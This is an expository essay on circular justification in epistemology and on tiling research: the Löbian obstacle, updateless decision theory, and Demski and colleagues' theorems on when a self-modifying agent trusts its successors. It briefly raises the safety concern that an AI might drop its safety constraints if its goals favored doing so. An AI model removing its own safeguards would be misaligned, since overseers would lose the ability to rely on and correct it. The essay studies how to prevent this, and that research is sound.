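Bondy and Delaplante tentatively conclude that epistemically circular arguments are never legitimate. This seems right when a source has no chance of failing the test, as with Roxanne's fuel gauge. But some sources can fail tests that rely on them. If a fortune-teller's crystal ball shows on Monday that it will rain on Tuesday, and then shows a clear sky on Tuesday, the fortune-teller has a reason to doubt it. Similarly, we could have used perception to find that predictions based on perception usually fail. Passing many tests like these is some evidence for a source, though a source could also pass them by being consistently wrong.

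A complete ban on epistemic circularity might also force us to either accept scepticism or deny that we can justify some beliefs without inferring them from others. Bondy and Delaplante discuss an argument for this by the philosopher Michael Bergmann. They admit that it has some force but set it aside, partly because nobody has ruled out scepticism. Bergmann thinks that this kind of circularity is harmful only when we doubt the source or ought to. His example of harmful circularity is a juror who doubts a witness, hears that the witness has claimed to be trustworthy, and is immediately convinced.

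### Rival coherent systems

A fortune-teller whose crystal ball never contradicted itself could have an entirely coherent set of beliefs. In a discussion under a LessWrong post by Gordon Worley, a commenter objected that circular justification "justifies too much". Demski replied that coherentists shouldn't accept just anything coherent, and that each person should require something like coherence with the rest of their own beliefs. The commenter agreed that this rules out more, but pointed out that it still doesn't lead everyone to a single truth. People who disagree deeply enough about what counts as evidence might never agree, even with the same information.

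Demski thought that no theory could guarantee agreement on the truth in every case, because information is limited. For example, we couldn't decide every undecidable mathematical statement even with infinite time to think. He therefore didn't see the lack of a guarantee as a good objection to any one theory. The commenter answered that the main problem was disagreement among people with the same information, and that if we give up on convergence, we can't consistently regard our own views as obviously right and the other side's as indefensible.

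Yudkowsky's urn example shows how observation can sometimes help. Two people have seen the same nine balls drawn. One thinks the next ball has a 4/11 chance of being red, and the other thinks it has a 7/11 chance. Both views are coherent. If they keep drawing without putting any back and a twenty-first ball comes out, the urn can't have started with only ten red and ten white balls, as the second person assumed. If the second person had given the first person's view any credence, and had considered no other possibilities, they will now accept it. If they had given it no credence, they can't come to accept it by the usual rule for updating on evidence.

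A commenter on *Circular Reasoning* suggested that observation is also what bad circles lack. They think beliefs support one another through chains that branch and rejoin, with no bottom level, and that the best set of beliefs is the one most consistent with itself and with what we observe. In their view, a tight circle that makes no reference to observation is almost worthless as evidence. Someone replied that it would be better to say such an argument lacks empirical support than to call it circular. This fits Demski's advice to criticise the content of circular arguments, and Yudkowsky's complaint about the sheet of paper.

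Observation can't settle everything, though. If Alston is right, we probably can't show that our observations are reliable without relying on observation. Another commenter pointed out that observations don't determine how we should interpret them. Suppose Bob prays for a sick friend and she recovers. Bob may count her recovery as evidence for God, while Alice, who also saw it, does not. They could compare many patients, some prayed for and some not, but this would help only if they first agreed on what the different results would mean.

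## Can an agent justify trusting its own reasoning?

Yudkowsky's reflective loops raise a practical problem for designers of artificial agents that can rewrite themselves. Such an agent will use its current way of reasoning to decide whether to keep it, and its designers want to know in advance what it will decide.

Demski connects the regress argument to the tiling problem in a footnote to *Circular Reasoning*. He has the feeling that Yudkowsky's essay was "gesturing in the direction of Tiling", and he conjectures that Yudkowsky would regard a full solution to the tiling problem as a complete answer to the regress argument, because it would show exactly how agents should think about justifying themselves. The essay appeared five years before the paper on tiling that Yudkowsky wrote with Marcello Herreshoff, and Demski doesn't argue in the post that a tiling result would answer the regress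 argument.

### Tiling and trust

An agent is reflectively stable if, given the chance to change how it reasons or decides, it would not prefer to. A related idea, tiling, applies to particular properties. A set of properties tiles if an agent that has them has no motive to change them in itself or its successors, so they repeat over time like tiles across a floor. A single property rarely tiles alone. For example, an agent that avoids harm by checking its plans must also keep the habit of checking if it is to go on avoiding harm.

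AI safety researchers care about this question because a safeguard won't last if the system's goals favor removing it. In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), a call for people to work on tiling with him, Demski writes that if an AI would drop its safety constraints given the chance, "we are effectively in a fight with it".

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) treats an agent as a series of moments at which it makes decisions. One moment trusts another if, given the opportunity to modify the other, it does not prefer to do so. Trust in this sense is always relative to a list of possible modifications. It is weaker than trust in the usual sense, since an agent that cared about nothing would "trust" every successor.

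Tiling researchers also require that an agent be able to trust a successor without predicting its particular actions, which they call the Vingean principle. We can trust a chess program to play well without knowing its next move, and if we could work out every move ourselves we wouldn't need the program. Some earlier models of self-reasoning agents don't meet this requirement because they use reflective oracles, imaginary devices that let a computation look ahead to the output of any computation, including itself. Trust is easy for such an agent, but Demski points out that nothing in our universe seems able to compute this way.

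The Vingean principle reminded Demski of Yudkowsky's essay. Yudkowsky judges a step of reasoning by how well that general kind of reasoning works. Similarly, a Vingean agent has to judge its successor's actions by the general procedure that will produce them.

### The obstacle for agents that rely on proofs

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) studies agents that act only on proofs. Suppose such an agent takes an action only after proving it safe, and is considering whether to build a successor that works the same way from the same axioms. The agent knows that the successor will prove each action safe before taking it. To conclude that these actions are safe, the agent also has to know that whatever the axioms prove is true.

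Löb's theorem prevents this. It applies to any formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of inference, that is strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. If the system proves "if A is provable in this system, then A", it already proves A. The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

1. Suppose the system proves "if A is provable in this system, then A".
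2. Add "A is false" as a new axiom. The enlarged system now proves that A is not provable in the original one.
3. If A is not provable in the original system, adding "A is false" cannot create a contradiction. The enlarged system can follow this reasoning, so it proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's result, the enlarged system must be inconsistent.
5. Adding "A is false" creates a contradiction only if the original system proves A. So it does prove A.

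A system that endorsed all its own proofs would have to prove the statement in step 1 for every A, including "0 = 1", and would then prove that 0 = 1. A consistent system can therefore endorse its proofs of A only if it already proves A. So the agent could trust its successor about an action only if it had its own proof that the action was safe. Under the Vingean principle, the agent wasn't supposed to need to check each action.

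By Löb's theorem, if a formal system can prove that A's provability implies A, then it can prove A. This resembles the commenter's formula for circular reasoning, "(A implies A) implies A", with provability added. So a formal system that completely trusts its own proofs does reason in the worst kind of circle, and can prove anything.

The agent could instead build a successor with weaker axioms, because a stronger system can prove a weaker one consistent. But then each generation could prove less than the last. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found some technical ways around the obstacle, but did not propose them as designs for realistic agents.

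Stuart Armstrong observed in the same year that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. An agent that works with probabilities only has to expect that leaving its successor alone will turn out at least as well as changing it, rather than prove that the successor will never go wrong. The post *Probabilistic Tiling (Preliminary Attempt)* outlined some conditions for tiling in such agents, but described the probabilistic setting as far less explored than the proof-based one.

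Demski said in a comment under *Seeking Collaborators* that he had lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem. He thinks probabilistic results can be strong enough, with "much less suspicious-looking solutions", and that maximising expected value is a better way to understand agents. He would also rather prove that a system as a whole is safe than have it prove that every action is safe.

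### Agents that decide everything at once

Demski and colleagues prove their theorems for agents that follow updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent picks the response to its situation that is best according to its prior beliefs, without first updating on being in that situation.

The usual illustration is a problem called counterfactual mugging. A perfect predictor of your behavior flips a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it gives you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the flip, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45 on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once you have seen heads, paying just loses you $10.

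An agent that updates on seeing heads will refuse to pay. It is not reflectively stable, because before the flip it would have wanted to rewrite itself to pay. A UDT agent pays without needing to rewrite itself, because it still evaluates the choice from its prior, where tails has a probability of one half.

Dai proposed two versions of UDT. UDT 1.0 chooses one action at a time, picking whichever would have the highest expected utility as a response to the present observation. UDT 1.1 compares whole policies, which specify an action for every possible observation, and follows the best one. In a footnote, Demski and colleagues admit both definitions are "in a sense, circular", because the agent's choice depends on what it expects to follow from that same choice. They say quines, programs that can reproduce their own code, resolve this.

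Theorem 1, which is about UDT 1.1, assumes that the expected utility of a policy depends only on the behaviour it leads to. Some assumption of this kind is necessary because an agent could otherwise lose utility just for staying the same.

Suppose a robot is considering a policy of rewiring itself today so that it will turn left tomorrow. It could instead pretend to rewire itself today and turn left tomorrow anyway. Nobody watching could tell the difference, so by assumption the two policies are equally good. Every self-modifying policy has such a counterpart, so UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers to modify itself, though the theorem allows it to be indifferent.

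Demski and colleagues do not find this very satisfying. UDT 1.1 settles every choice in a single calculation, so no part of the agent has to trust another part. A powerful agent also could not realistically work out its response to everything in advance.

### Two buttons

UDT 1.0 comes closer to satisfying the Vingean principle, because it makes each choice while uncertain about the others. But this uncertainty can also trap it. Demski and colleagues imagine asking an agent to press a red or a green button, erasing its memory of the choice, then telling it that this is the second time and asking again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. It knows these rules throughout.

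Let p be the agent's probability that its other press is red, and suppose p doesn't depend on which button it presses now. Pressing green is then worth 10(1 − p) dollars and pressing red is worth 5p dollars, so red is better whenever p is above 2/3. If p is 0.9, red is worth $4.50 and green only $1.

An agent will therefore press whichever color it expects to press, red or green, and its expectation will be correct. Each press gives the agent a reason for the other, and both the red and green patterns support themselves, although one pays half as much.

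Demski and colleagues use the example only to show what is wrong with UDT 1.0, but it also bears on justification. An agent that re-examines two choices one at a time, holding the other fixed, can approve of both and still do badly. The same could happen to someone who re-examines beliefs by removing each one in turn and re-estimating it from the rest. Two mistaken beliefs might each survive because the other was still in place.

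Reviewing both presses together would reveal the problem. If the agent could press green now and also force itself to press green the other time, it would expect $10 and prefer to do so. Whether the agent trusts itself therefore depends on which modifications are available.

Even a joint review can't correct every mistake. Suppose the agent wrongly believes that two red presses pay $20, and is sure its other press will be red. It prefers not to change either press or both, so it presses red both times and gets $5. All the expected utilities in *Understanding Trust* come from the agent's own beliefs, so an agent can be reflectively stable even when those beliefs are wrong.

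### What the agent has to believe about itself

For UDT 1.0 to tile, Demski and colleagues have to exclude traps like the red buttons, which they do directly in Theorem 2. They keep the fairness assumption and add that if another policy is at least as good as the agent's own, the agent must judge each action in that policy to be at least as good as its own action in the same situation. The red-pressing agent fails this condition because it rates two green presses above two red ones but a single green press below a single red one.

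To prove this, suppose that in some situation the agent strictly prefers a self-modifying action to every ordinary one. Its policy then includes that action. By fairness, the counterpart policy that behaves the same way without self-modification is equally good. By the new assumption, the agent must judge the counterpart's ordinary action to be at least as good as the self-modifying one, which contradicts the strict preference.

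Demski and colleagues criticise their own result here. They say the agent trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption that it believes its own decisions are good", not because of anything about how it makes decisions. Justifying trust this way is very close to arguing from A to A.

Theorem 3 replaces these two assumptions with five narrower ones. Suppose that on its first press, the agent can choose a self-modifying action that presses green and forces the second press to be green.

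| Assumption | What it means for the two buttons |
|---|---|
| Limited Self-Modification | The action fixes only one other press and sets off no further modifications |
| Fine-Grained Fairness | The action is worth the same as simply pressing green, given that the second press will be green anyway |
| Faith in Joint Argmax | If the second press is whichever button belongs to the best pair, the agent expects to do at least as well now as the best pair would do |
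| Action Coordination | The agent is certain that the button that looks best for the second press on its own also belongs to the best pair |
| Knowledge of Decision Procedure | The agent is certain that its second press will be whichever button looks best on its own |

By fairness, the self-modifying action is worth $10, the value of two green presses, and no pair of presses is worth more. Because the agent has faith in the argmax (the option with the highest value), it expects at least $10 from pressing green now if its second press is the one in the best pair. The agent is certain that the button for that second press will look best on its own, and that it will press that button. So it expects at least $10 from simply pressing green, and has no reason to self-modify.

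The agent reasons from a general description of how it chooses, as the Vingean principle requires. It doesn't need to know in advance that its second press will be green.

But the faith assumption is very strong, because it requires the agent to expect the full $10 from pressing green. Suppose the agent meets the other four conditions but is only 90% sure that its later calculation will favour green. Pressing green is then worth $9, while forcing the second press is worth $10, so the agent prefers to modify itself. The assumption rules this case out. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle".

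None of these proofs is mathematically circular, because each derives its conclusion from stated assumptions, and someone with no sympathy for UDT can check them. The circularity returns when we ask why the agent should believe the assumptions about itself, since it can only rely on its own reasoning. Theorem 2 more or less assumes that the agent thinks well of its own decisions. Theorem 3 is more informative because it separates the agent's knowledge of how it decides from its confidence that deciding this way will work out well. Only that confidence is self-trust, and Theorem 3 still assumes it, so the circularity remains.

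Reflective stability is also a test that agents can fail. Demski says in *Seeking Collaborators* that tiling rules out most existing decision theories. Passing the test therefore gives some reason to trust an agent's reasoning, unlike checking a fuel gauge against itself, which would always show agreement. But like coherence in *Circular Reasoning*, reflective stability excludes some systems without singling out one of the rest.

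The choice of prior remains open. In *Coherent Care* (2026), a careful case for UDT, Demski says that a decision problem doesn't come with a prior, so a UDT agent has to supply one. He calls this a real drawback and says that UDT's supporters still have to explain what a prior is in real life. Theorem 3 doesn't require a sensible prior. Its assumptions concern how the agent expects its choices to fit together, so even one of Yudkowsky's minds that learns backwards from experience could satisfy them.

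The current tiling theorem explains how an agent can approve of its own way of deciding given its prior, but someone making the regress argument would then ask what justifies the prior. A more complete theorem could include conditions on learning.

### Making the theorems more realistic

The prior is a particular problem for agents with limited computing power. *Understanding Trust* draws on logical induction, a method that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues developed in 2016 for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. A logical inductor becomes more coherent as it calculates, but its early beliefs are basically arbitrary, and UDT seems to recommend that an agent defer to them.

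Demski and colleagues want such an agent to act as if it had updated on what it has since worked out, whenever doing so benefits it. They don't yet know how to achieve this, partly because it is unclear what should count as an observation when an agent learns something just by thinking longer. They conjecture that some extra conditions would lead to "more realistic (if still woefully unrealistic)" tiling results.

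*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, an unsigned manuscript probably by the alignment researcher Eduard Kapelko, whose website hosts it, tries to weaken the faith assumption. It first shows that if the agent's expectation is lower than the assumption requires, and the other assumptions hold, the agent's preference for modifying itself can't exceed the shortfall. For the agent that was 90% sure of pressing green, the shortfall was $1, and it preferred the modification by exactly $1.

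The manuscript then argues that this shortfall averages out to zero if the agent faces the same choices repeatedly and learns from the results. In one version, the agent must keep trying every combination of actions, though ever more rarely, and each combination must have a stable average payoff. An agent stuck on red would sometimes press green both times and discover that this yields a higher payoff. It could rely on something like a track record instead of faith, and it would have chances to find out that it was wrong.

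Demski's next paper, *Communication & Trust* (2025), addresses a different simplification in *Understanding Trust*, which sets self-modifying actions apart from all others and assumes that they always work. In the later paper, the agent assigns every action some chance of disrupting its computation. This is closer to the situation of a real robot, which might damage its circuits by walking across a wet floor. According to Demski's writing notes (2025), the paper grew out of Garrabrant's suggestion that "communication" between instances of a UDT agent could improve the earlier theorems. Demski regards the result as an incremental improvement.

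Demski acknowledges that this work is far from practical use. *Understanding Trust* describes its results as mathematical sketches and says tiling theorems have "a long way to go" before they can offer significant practical advice. When Demski wrote *Seeking Collaborators*, he knew of nobody else who had worked on tiling and was still doing so.

Demski has since moved away from the search for a perfect decision theory. According to his page at MATS, a mentoring programme for which he supervises research, he now prioritises a model closer to what happens at leading AI companies. The model has two logical inductors, one representing human scientific and philosophical progress and the other progress in AI, and he asks when the first should trust the second. The human side can check the AI's conclusions against its own evidence, an outside check that an agent judging itself lacks, but it still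 has to use its own methods to decide whether the AI has passed.
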